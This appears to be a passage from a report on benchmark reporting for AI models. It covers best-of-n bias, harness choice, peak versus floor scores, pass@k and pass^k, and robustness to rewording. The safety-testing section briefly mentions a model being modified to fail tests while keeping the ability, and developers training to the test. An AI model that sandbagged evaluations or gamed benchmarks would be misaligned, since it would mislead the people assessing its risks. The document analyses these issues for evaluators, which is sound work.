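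A complete self-report would change AI announcements more than any other rule in the table. Developers now choose which benchmarks to show, and MLPerf also allows this. MLPerf's organizers considered requiring results on every component, as the older processor benchmark SPEC CPU does, but decided against it because many AI chips are built for one kind of work. That reason applies less to a model sold as a general assistant.

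Outside checking finds errors even when the rules are detailed. In the first round of MLPerf's inference benchmark, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released only 166 of the results. Some systems had missed the accuracy target or the time limit, and some companies had misread the rules. Automated checks caught many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to go through the entries. MLCommons also has competitors review each other's entries, with a week to file objections and then about two weeks for discussion and corrections. Competitors have a good reason to look hard for errors, though they also vote on disputes about their own results.

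### The bonus from reporting the best of several runs

There is also a statistical argument for fixing the settings in advance. A developer that tries several settings and reports only the best result will, on average, report a higher score than one that tests a single setting, even if the settings make no difference.

Suppose a model's true score is 60% at each of five settings. Each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the others. A 150-task benchmark would be about this noisy if the model had a 60% chance on every task. (On real benchmarks a model passes some tasks nearly always and others almost never, which makes the total steadier.)

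One run is as likely to land above 60% as below it. The highest of five runs will usually be above, because all five would have to come out low for it to be below. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that all five runs stay below a given level is the chance for one run raised to the fifth power. Averaging over all the levels the maximum could take puts it 1.163 standard deviations above the true score:

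expected bonus = 1.163 × 4 ≈ 4.7 points

The developer would report about 64.7% for a model whose true score is 60%. This gap grows with the number of settings, but at a decreasing rate.

| Settings tried | Standard deviations above the true score | Bonus with 4-point noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 points |

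If two companies had equally good models and one tried ten settings while the other tried two, the first would seem to lead by about 4 points. A reader can't correct for this unless both companies disclose how many settings they tried.

In practice the bonus is probably smaller, because the noise in different runs is partly shared. A faulty grader, for example, may reject correct answers in all five runs. Shared noise moves all the scores up or down together, so choosing the highest one gains nothing from it. Only the part that differs between runs contributes. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the bonus becomes:

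expected bonus = 1.163 × 4 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 it falls from 4.7 to 3.3 points, and with 0.9 to about 1.5.

The bonus also shrinks when one setting is clearly better than the others. If the highest effort level adds 20 points, it will score best nearly every time, and its score will be about right. The problem is worst when the settings are close together. GPT-6 Astra's results with the Provider Adapter harness are a mild case. ARC Prize reports scores for six effort levels, ranging from 96.7% to 99.9% with an average of 98.3%. The best score came from a level called "high", although two levels above it allow more reasoning. Some of the 1.6-point gap between the best score and the average may be luck, but that is far too small to explain why the other harness scored only 62.7%.

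In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured a related bias on real data. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts at each question, and calculated the accuracy someone would get by choosing the best model for each question. The simple method takes the model that did best in the ten attempts and uses its observed success rate, which favours models that were lucky. Compared with corrected estimates, this method overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%.

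The size of the bias varied widely between benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the simple method gave 53.6% and the corrected one 49.1%. On GPQA Diamond both gave 99.0%, because luck can add little when nearly every question has a model that always gets it right. In simulations, Fowler and colleagues also found less bias when the models' results were correlated, which is consistent with the formula above.

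These figures measure the bonus from trying five settings only indirectly, because Fowler and colleagues chose a model for each question, while a developer usually chooses one setting for a whole benchmark. Their corrected figures are also extrapolated from only ten attempts. The researchers think ordinary benchmarks understate what AI can do, because a user with several models and several attempts can solve more than any single run shows. Their results support correcting a maximum for luck more than banning it.

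A developer can remove the bonus and still search for a good setting. It can try any number of settings, choose one, then rerun the test and report only the new score. The noise in the new run did not affect the choice, so it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Fixing the setting beforehand has the same effect and is easier for an outsider to check.

### A neutral harness may not be neutral

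The most serious objection to fixed test conditions is that the same software can suit some models better than others. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% rather than 99.9% with the Standard harness, which drops the model's hidden reasoning between requests. A model that relies on that reasoning has to start over from its notes, so it loses more than a model that writes fuller notes.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a reasonable standard for a test of AGI, but it is less useful to a company choosing a model, because the company can use whatever memory features the provider sells. ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both harnesses, conceding that one set of conditions could not serve both purposes.

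The ITU fixed the test surroundings but not the developers' schedulers. MLPerf fixes the data, the software that sends the requests and the accuracy check, and leaves the rest of the system to the company that enters it, within the rules. By analogy, an AI tester would fix the tasks, the budget and the grader, and let each developer supply a general-purpose harness. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to this than the Standard harness. The telecoms and MLPerf precedents therefore offer weaker support for a common harness than for common conditions.

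Letting developers supply the harness favors companies with more engineers, since they can tune more. MLPerf's training benchmark limits which settings a company may tune, partly to protect entrants that can't afford long searches. During the review, a company may also adopt a competitor's settings and resubmit its result, provided it changes nothing else. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* reports that several entries improved this way in the first two rounds. AI testers could similarly publish each harness and let rivals rerun their models with it.

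The boundary also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. A rule against outside help would have excluded the technique at first, then allowed it once OpenAI built it in. The paper predicts that the best general ideas from today's harnesses will also be built into models.

MLPerf's designers had a similar problem with preparing input data. A phone can receive images from its own camera in an ideal format, but a website that accepts photographs from users cannot. They concluded that "there is no vendor- or application-neutral preprocessing" and left that step out of the timing. They also banned caching, or storing the answers to common requests, because they could not model it realistically, even though real services do it all the time. Such choices make results comparable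 but less like real use.

### Tuning to a fixed test

A test that stays the same also gives developers time to learn it. The usual cautionary example is European fuel-economy testing. Carmakers ran every car through the same laboratory driving cycle, and over the years the gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption grew.

The growth of the gap did more harm than its existence. If every car used 10% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, buyers could still compare cars and allow for the difference. Suppose instead that a model's laboratory figure falls from 6.0 to 5.0 litres per 100 km between generations, while its consumption on the road falls only from 6.6 to 6.5. The gap grows from 10% to 30%, and a buyer who expects to save about 17% of the fuel saves less than 2%. A rival car whose maker tuned less for the test could also look worse in the brochure despite using less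 fuel on the road.

Europe responded by adopting a new driving cycle and requiring on-board monitoring of cars' fuel use, but it kept a common test. Defenders of common conditions can fairly point out that without one, it would have been much harder to notice the growing gap between fuel use in the test and on the road. The case counts against tests that nobody updates or checks against real driving.

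AI developers have the same incentive. Chollet and colleagues describe the common complaint that companies "train to the test" to get high scores for marketing. AI testers can defend against this by keeping their questions secret, which is not possible with a published driving cycle. ARC Prize scores commercial models on unpublished tasks and requires the companies that host the models not to keep the data. It still has to send the tasks to those companies' computers, so it calls this set "semi-private" and accepts that some may leak. It checks for problems by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

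It also requires commercial providers on its verified leaderboard to have revenue above $10 million a month. The idea is that a company with many paying customers has to make its model work on their tasks as well as on the benchmark. This is a weak safeguard, because a large company can tune its model for both, and the rule excludes small developers who may be honest.

Keeping test questions secret solves only part of the problem, because developers can train a model on public tasks of the same type, and it can become good at that kind of puzzle without having seen the ones in the test. Chollet and colleagues warn of "new forms of benchmark contamination", since current models reason best in areas their training has covered.

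MLPerf's data is public, so it relies on rules and spot checks. It bans any optimization that exploits the test and would not work in real use. Reviewers can change the random seed that determines the pattern of requests, or swap in different data, and see whether the system slows down or becomes less accurate. Someone testing an AI model could similarly reword the tasks or change the file names and see whether the score drops. By 2025, MLCommons was also adding benchmarks faster to keep up with new models (AIwire, 2025).

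Replacing a test with a new version makes progress harder to track. A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't directly show how much it has improved on a predecessor tested on ARC-AGI-2, unless someone runs both models on both versions. Testers could run the old and new versions alongside each other for a year, which would cost more but would show how much of the apparent progress on the old test carries over to the new one.

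## The case for reporting the best result a system can reach

Fixed conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. The tester has to pick a harness, a time limit and a budget, and any of these may be more restrictive than what users have. Some buyers will set the model up better than the tester did. People who assess a model's dangers have to allow for attackers who do the same, and users who can easily spot wrong answers may not mind getting many of them. All three groups have a reason to want the peak score, but their reasons differ, and a figure that is useful to one group can mislead another.

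### Buyers who choose their own settings

OpenAI says it changed two harness settings for ARC-AGI-3 "to better match real-world performance", and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. This is a good argument, because a company that builds a product on GPT-6 Astra can use the same settings. ARC Prize also found that, on the games solved with both harnesses, the higher-scoring harness, the Provider Adapter, used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that developers charge for).

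Many buyers supply the whole harness themselves. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, put GPT-6 Astra into Devin's own harness on launch day. A company like that will write the software around the model itself, so it wants to know what the model can do inside good software. A score from a minimal harness doesn't measure that.

Benchmarks also impose limits that customers don't face. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model tries to attack 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and each run stops after 300 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under that limit and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI says customers using the highest effort level would have no such cap, so those who relied on the 5.5% score would have underrated the model by about half.

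OpenAI nevertheless left the 5.5% in its results table, next to 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and put the 11.5% in a footnote. Someone who reads only the table sees a sevenfold improvement. With the higher figure, the improvement is about 3.4-fold, assuming GPT-6 Astra's score would not also have risen. A developer who thinks the best result is the fair one to report should also report it for the model it wants to beat.

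The case for reporting the best result fails when buyers can't use the setting that produced it. OpenAI's announcement opens with a 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards it puts on its products. The version it launched refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, so a security firm that bought access that day because of the score would have had its exploit requests refused. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for some users over the following weeks.

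It also fails when few people use an available setting. At launch, GPT-6 Astra could keep searchable notes on a long coding job, but only if users switched the feature on in a configuration file. OpenAI expected to make it the default within weeks. A score that depended on those notes would have been a peak score in the first month but could have reflected typical performance by the second.

Price matters too. The Poetiq harness described earlier multiplied the cost of a task by about 38, which a buyer might accept for one hard problem but not for ten thousand invoices. The argument therefore supports reporting the best result at settings that a customer can select on the day of the announcement, with the cost of those settings printed beside it, rather than the best result at any level of effort.

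### An upper bound for safety assessment

Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs to know the most it can do. A successful test proves that the model can do the task, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it can't. The tester may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped the run too early, and an attacker might not make the same mistakes.

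Testers use elicitation to rule out such explanations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the usual techniques in its July 2025 paper, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A tester can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it a command line, have it write several answers and pick the best, or set several copies to criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. A tester who skips them may in effect be assessing a much smaller model than the one an attacker will use.

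Letting a model work for longer can change the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimated how long a task the best models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Many criminals could afford the larger budget. At GPT-6 Astra's standard prices, 50 million tokens cost between $500 and $2,500, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes (OpenAI charges separate rates for stored text that the model reuses).

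An inference budget large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger budgets than benchmarks usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A tester who kept the old budget to make results comparable would have missed part of the progress.

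Other people may also find a better way to use the model after its release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to a complex harness that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's coding tool in 2025. Building one takes some skill but costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy it once the method is known. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also covers resources that a developer's testers never had, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws.

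Several organisations have written down how hard a tester should try to get a model's best result. The most detailed procedure comes from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The tester gives the model extra training in following instructions and using tools, then runs it on practice tasks that are separate from the final test and sorts the failures into types.

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability. The model refused on ethical grounds, for example, or a bug cut off the instructions. The tester fixes the problem and runs the task again, or simply counts the run as a success.
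- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. The tester makes an honest effort to cure them on the practice tasks, and any that still occur in the final test stay failures.
- In a tradeoff, a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry would cause errors elsewhere. The tester can patch these failures in the final test, or work on them beforehand and accept what remains.

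METR wants testers to use whichever version of the model or harness scores highest. The testers finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their score. METR labels this guidance version 0.1 and warns that it can err in either direction, because a tester may mistake a real failure for a spurious one or the reverse.

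The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, gives similar advice. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) asks testers to match their effort to what realistic adversaries would invest, from experts who can strip out a model's safety training to novices who rely on well-known tricks. It recommends testing a version of the model that seldom refuses, and either adding a margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet or treating the result as valid for a limited time. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that testing only in English may understate what a model can do, because some of the relevant technical knowledge is in other languages.

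AISI's protocol focuses more on sound experiments. AISI asks researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study and record the techniques that did not help. It now also tests models at several budgets and checks whether the difficulty of the hardest task a model can solve is still rising at the largest budget.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary safety rules for developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match it to both the people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. Developers who don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*,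 2025).

None of these procedures produces a true upper bound, because somebody else may get more out of the model than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues call the absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and would have developers ask what an actor with given resources could achieve in a given time. Running out of hard tasks makes the problem worse. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which could do about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, because the model had already solved most of METR's tasks. An assessor therefore has to add a margin to the peak score and use judgement to decide how large it should be.

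These arguments strongly support putting a peak score in a risk report, but not in an advertisement. METR lets a tester count a failed run as a success if the cause of the failure is easy to fix. That is prudent for estimating what an attacker might manage, but in an advertisement it would credit the product with work it did not do. Reporting the best of several runs also inflates the score through luck, which is harmless in a risk report because it errs on the side of caution. The Frontier Model Forum notes that missing a dangerous ability has worse consequences than doing some unnecessary testing, but a buyer is harmed more by a score that is too high than by one that is too low.

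The developer's incentives also reverse, because it wants a high score in an advertisement, but a low score in a risk report may spare it some costly safeguards. METR mentions the concern that someone might modify a model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps the underlying ability. The report therefore needs to describe the elicitation in detail. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't try hard enough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the weaker parts of all three.

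The 100% score on ExploitBench suits a safety assessment but not a launch announcement, because customers could not buy what it describes on launch day. OpenAI needed this kind of evidence when it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework.

### Answers that are cheap to check

In some kinds of work, failed attempts waste little besides computation. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best result of 240. The theorem would be just as true if the model had failed a hundred times first. A computer can quickly check every step of a proof written in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, so people can discard the failed attempts without reading them.

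The number of attempts this takes depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Call the expected number N. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search starts again from the same position:

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, which gives N = 1/p

OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts or the cost behind the prime number result, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the model reads 3 million tokens and writes 1 million in one attempt at a machine-checked proof. At GPT-6 Astra's standard prices, that costs $30 plus $50, or $80. If 2% of attempts succeed, a proof takes 50 attempts and costs $4,000 on average. The model would score 2% on a benchmark of such problems that allowed one attempt at each, and a mathematician might conclude that it was useless.

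The expected number is only an average. Fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one proof (pass@50). A mathematician who wanted a 95% chance would have to budget nearly $12,000 for 149 attempts.

Each attempt also needs checking. If an attempt costs a and a check costs c, the expected total is:

(a + c) / p

The table compares three ways of checking, for a task that a specialist would do for $10,000.

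| How someone checks each attempt | Cost of a check | Total if 2% succeed | Total if 10% succeed | Total if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof checker runs | $1 | $4,050 | $810 | $81 |
| A specialist reads it for two hours | $300 | $19,000 | $3,800 | $380 |
| A specialist redoes the work | $10,000 | $504,000 | $100,800 | $10,080 |

With the proof checker, the model is worth using even if it succeeds only 2% of the time. With a specialist reading every attempt, it has to succeed at least 3.8% of the time to cost less than the $10,000. In the last row, checking costs as much as doing the work, so even a model that is always right saves nothing, because the user still pays that amount plus the cost of the model.

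The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and a benchmark average can't show that. If a model scores 2% because it always solves the same two problems in a hundred, a mathematician could pay for a thousand attempts at one of the other 98 and get nothing. After 149 failures, it is usually sensible to conclude that p is lower than 2%, not that success is near.

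The check must be accurate as well as easy to run. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. If a system makes 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate, the checker accepts the 20 right answers and about 10 of the 980 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers are wrong. Proof checkers are much more reliable, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Software tests are weaker, since a program can pass every test and still break something that nobody thought to test.

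McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run to measure how much they gain from knowing whether their answers are correct. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. In the other half, it learned only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, further submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Models can run code on FrontierMath to test some of their own ideas. AISI likewise finds that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work.

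Even the gains reported without feedback are larger than a user could expect to get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, but a user without the answer key has to pick one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because a model that found a working fix kept it. In a small pilot, a second model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

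Counting the best of many attempts is therefore a poor choice for medical advice and for legal memos, where a lawyer would have to read every cited judgment to know which draft to trust. Some failed attempts also do harm that a later success doesn't undo, such as when an agent sends a customer an incorrect email or deletes the wrong folder.

### Which readers need a peak score

Safety assessors need a peak score and an account of how hard the testers tried to reach it. So do people who defend computer networks, since they have to plan for attackers with time and money. A mathematician with a proof checker needs the success rate over many attempts and the price of each attempt. A software company that writes its own harness needs the best result at settings it can buy.

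Someone typing a question into a chat app does not need a peak score, and neither does a manager choosing an assistant to draft letters that staff must read line by line before sending. They could even pick the wrong model by relying on one, because the model that performs best with unlimited effort may not be the best at the default setting.

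## The case for publishing peak, typical and floor figures together

A mathematician with a proof checker and a manager who reads every draft need different figures, but a developer can publish peak, typical and floor figures together. Computer manufacturers have published something close to this since the 1990s, under rules from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit whose members include the manufacturers.

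### SPEC's base and peak results

SPEC CPU measures how fast a computer runs demanding programs, such as a chess engine, an atmospheric model and the Python interpreter. SPEC (2026) released the current version, SPEC CPU 2026, in May. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, which the tester uses a compiler to translate into processor instructions. A compiler has many options, called flags, and some combinations produce faster programs than others. SPEC notes in its overview that any single level of tuning "might seem arbitrary" to people who care about a different level, so it allows two.

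The base result is for users who want speed without tuning each program separately, and the peak result is for those who will put in more work. The SPEC run rules for 2026 separate the two, with a few exceptions for programs that would not otherwise run.

| | Base | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler flags | The same for all programs in a suite that share a language | Chosen for each program |
| Trial runs that help the compiler optimize | Forbidden | Allowed, on separate training data |
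| Copies or threads running at once | One number for the whole suite | Can differ by program |
| Publication on SPEC's website | Required | Optional |

When a result page has both figures, they must come from one continuous run of SPEC's software, so they describe the same machine in the same state. The ITU took the average and cell-edge figures from one simulation for a similar reason.

SPEC also stops testers from choosing their fastest run. They either run each program three times and use the median, or run it twice and use the slower time. In the results SPEC (2026) published for an xFusion server, one program took 252, 250 and 249 seconds, so its score is based on the median, 250 seconds.

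Even for a peak result, the hardware and software must be on sale within three months of publication, and any technique that speeds up the benchmark must also help other programs. SPEC enforces the second condition. According to a note on a server result from SPEC (2023), the compiler used advance knowledge of one program's code and data to speed it up in a way that has little use elsewhere. SPEC stopped publishing results that rely on this technique, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports that the ruling affected more than 2,600 results for Intel's Xeon chips.

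Under a similar availability rule, OpenAI could have advertised its 100% score on ExploitBench only if it had firm plans to sell the model without safeguards within three months.

An AI developer following the base rules would choose one effort level, one harness and one set of general instructions, then keep them for every benchmark in its announcement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead published a table using the best effort level for each test. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, the model also received extra instructions about writing clean code, similar to some that OpenAI uses in its coding product. By SPEC's definitions, the whole table is a set of peak results.

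SPEC's pair of figures still falls slightly short of what an AI buyer needs. A manufacturer may try many sets of flags before choosing one for the base result, so that result reflects a well-chosen general setting, which may not be the one most customers have. SPEC also doesn't publish a floor figure. A floor would add little for processors, which take about the same time whenever they repeat a job, but an AI model's results can change from one run to the next.

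The rules have at least kept the plainer base figure in use. The xFusion page lists only base results, and ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, chose base rather than peak when it tested several processors with SPEC CPU 2026. These are only two examples, but neither the manufacturer nor the reviewer seems to have wanted to hide the base figure.

### Success at least once and success every time

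AI testers can get typical performance and two measures of consistency from the same set of attempts. Suppose a model tries a task n times and succeeds c times. The tester can then estimate pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (k successes in k attempts):

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The first formula subtracts from 1 the share of picks in which every attempt failed, and the second gives the share in which every attempt succeeded. The tester calculates both for each task, then averages each over all tasks.

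For a task with 8 successes in 10 attempts, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts. Every pick contains a success because only two attempts failed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. All five attempts succeed in 56 of the picks, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%.

The simpler method of raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k gives estimates that are too high on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on a task and gets two attempts. The true chance that both succeed is 25%. The model will have no successes a quarter of the time, one half the time and two a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 0%, 25% and 100% in those cases, for an average of 37.5%. The formula for pass^k gives 0%, 0% and 100%, which averages to the correct 25%.

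The two measures can distinguish models that score the same on one attempt. For example, model A might always solve the same 80% of tasks and never solve the rest, while model B has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| Attempts (k) | Model A, both measures | Model B, pass@k | Model B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 80% | over 99.99% | 10.7% |

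Model B is much better for someone who can easily check answers and try again, but a company that wants to automate a task without monitoring it is better off with Model A, provided the task is among the 80%. If the company gave Model B the same task every weekday, it would get through the week without a failure only about one week in three. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out this difference between predictable and random failures.

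Real models fall somewhere between A and B. On the software test SRE-Bench, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴, or 96%, within four. Its failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, where retrying does not help much.

A buyer still can't tell from these two figures what share of tasks the model would solve in all four attempts. One possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol never solves 31% of the tasks and solves each of the others 81% of the time. Another is that it always solves 41%, never solves 30%, and solves each of the remaining 29% half the time. Both possibilities fit OpenAI's figures to within a point, but the model would solve 30% of tasks in all four attempts in the first case and 43% in the second.

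GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. These scores are consistent with a model that can solve nearly every task but fails each about 11% of the time. Such a model would solve only a little over 60% of the tasks in all four attempts. OpenAI could settle the question for both models by publishing pass^4, which it can calculate from attempts it has already made.

Models that nearly tie on one attempt can differ widely over several. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, a third-party copy of a leaderboard for fixing bugs in real software, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 52.9% and GPT-5.2 an average of 51.7%. Within five attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solves 70.8% of tasks and GPT-5.2 solves 58.3%. The percentages fit a set of 48 tasks, so this gap amounts to only six tasks. Still, a programmer with good automatic tests would probably prefer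 Claude Opus 4.6, because it gains more from retrying. The copy has no pass^5 column to show whether GPT-5.2 was steadier.

### Rewording the question

Repeating a prompt tests only some of the variation that users meet, because people also phrase the same request in different ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They had a model write the rewordings, discarded those too close to the original, and used automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The researchers also turned off randomness in the models' word choice, so that differences in the answers would come from how the questions were worded.

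Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but in the worst case, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all wordings for about 23% of questions. Improvements on some questions cancelled out losses on others, so most of these changes did not show up in the average.

The 23% includes changes to or from "not attempted", a third verdict in the factual tests, as well as switches between right and wrong. GPT-3.5's verdict changed on 22% of questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. But the model got only 9% right with the original wording and 7% by majority verdict, so some of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which might not bother a user much.

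A second paper, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to six benchmarks and more than twenty models. For each question, it measured accessibility, the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. A typical question had 7 to 10 wordings. The paper then applied the formulas for pass@k and pass^k, using five different wordings in place of five repeated attempts.

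Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accessibility, 53% changed places depending on whether one success in five was enough or all five had to succeed. This is less surprising than it sounds. With two attempts and a success rate of p, the two measures always add up to twice the average:

1 − (1 − p)² + p² = 2p

If two models have the same average, the one with the higher pass@2 must have a pass^2 that is lower by the same amount. A similar tendency holds for five attempts, so models with nearly equal averages will often swap ranks between the two measures, even when the differences are trivial. Both gaps were larger than 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs.

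Some of those gaps were large enough to matter to a buyer, though. Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had almost the same average on MMLU, but Llama 3 scored 10.0 points higher when a model had to answer correctly under all five wordings of a question and 9.3 points lower when one correct answer was enough. Ranking all the models on a benchmark by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by the share of questions they answered correctly under every wording, so a floor is most useful for choosing between models with similar averages. Buyers who have narrowed the choice to two or three leading models are often in that position.

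Faghih and colleagues also compared rewording questions with repeating them, by asking four models each question in seven wordings, five times each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording changed the result more often than repetition did. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's results differed on 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. The rate of success on all five attempts was between 0.5 and 11.3 points lower with five wordings than with five repeats. Testers who calculate pass^k from identical prompts will therefore overstate how dependable a model is for people who phrase things their own way.

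An average can also understate the harm from a change to a model. When the researchers switched on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points, but the share of questions the models got right under every wording fell by 10.9 points. A company deciding whether to use that mode would learn more from the second figure.

Most of the models in the two papers are small or a few generations old, so the effects may differ in size for the best current models. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gave eight somewhat newer models 100 questions that most people would find easy, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away when your boat needs fixing. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, with 80.3% accuracy, and it answered 74.0% of the questions correctly in every run.

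Further down the list, the order depended on the measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had higher accuracy than GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%), but it answered fewer questions correctly every time (58% against 63%). A buyer who wanted steady answers would have picked the wrong model by looking only at accuracy.

Tang is inconsistent about the number of runs per question, which matters for the second measure. The paper gives ten runs per question, but also 300 responses per model for 100 questions, which makes three runs each. The published accuracies all fit fractions of 300, so three is probably right. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get 51% of them right in all three runs, but only 11% in all ten. Anyone who publishes pass^k has to state k, or readers can't compare it with another model's figure.

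### An AI counterpart of the cell-edge rate

The ITU's cell-edge rate is the rate that 95% of users meet or exceed. An AI tester would first have to decide whether an equivalent figure should cover 95% of runs, tasks, wordings or users, because the choice greatly affects the result.

Counting whole runs of a benchmark is easiest, but the result mostly reflects the benchmark's length. If Model B were run on a 100-task test many times, 95% of its scores would be about 73% or higher. On a 500-task test, that threshold would rise to about 77% because good and bad luck cancel out more fully over more tasks, even though the model would be no more reliable for its users.

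A floor calculated across tasks is closer to what users experience, but it will often be zero. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 31% of the SRE-Bench tasks in all four attempts, so its success rate on the 5th-percentile task was zero. Testers include very hard tasks to leave room for better models, so most models will fail more than 5% of a benchmark's tasks.

Testers can avoid the zeros by turning the question round. They would fix a success rate and report the share of tasks that reach it. Faghih and colleagues call this the reliability curve:

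R(τ) = share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ

For Model A, R(0.9) is 80%, because it always solves 80% of the tasks. For Model B it is zero, because its chance of solving any given task is below 90%. The ITU's voice requirement worked in much the same way, by limiting the share of callers who could suffer an outage.

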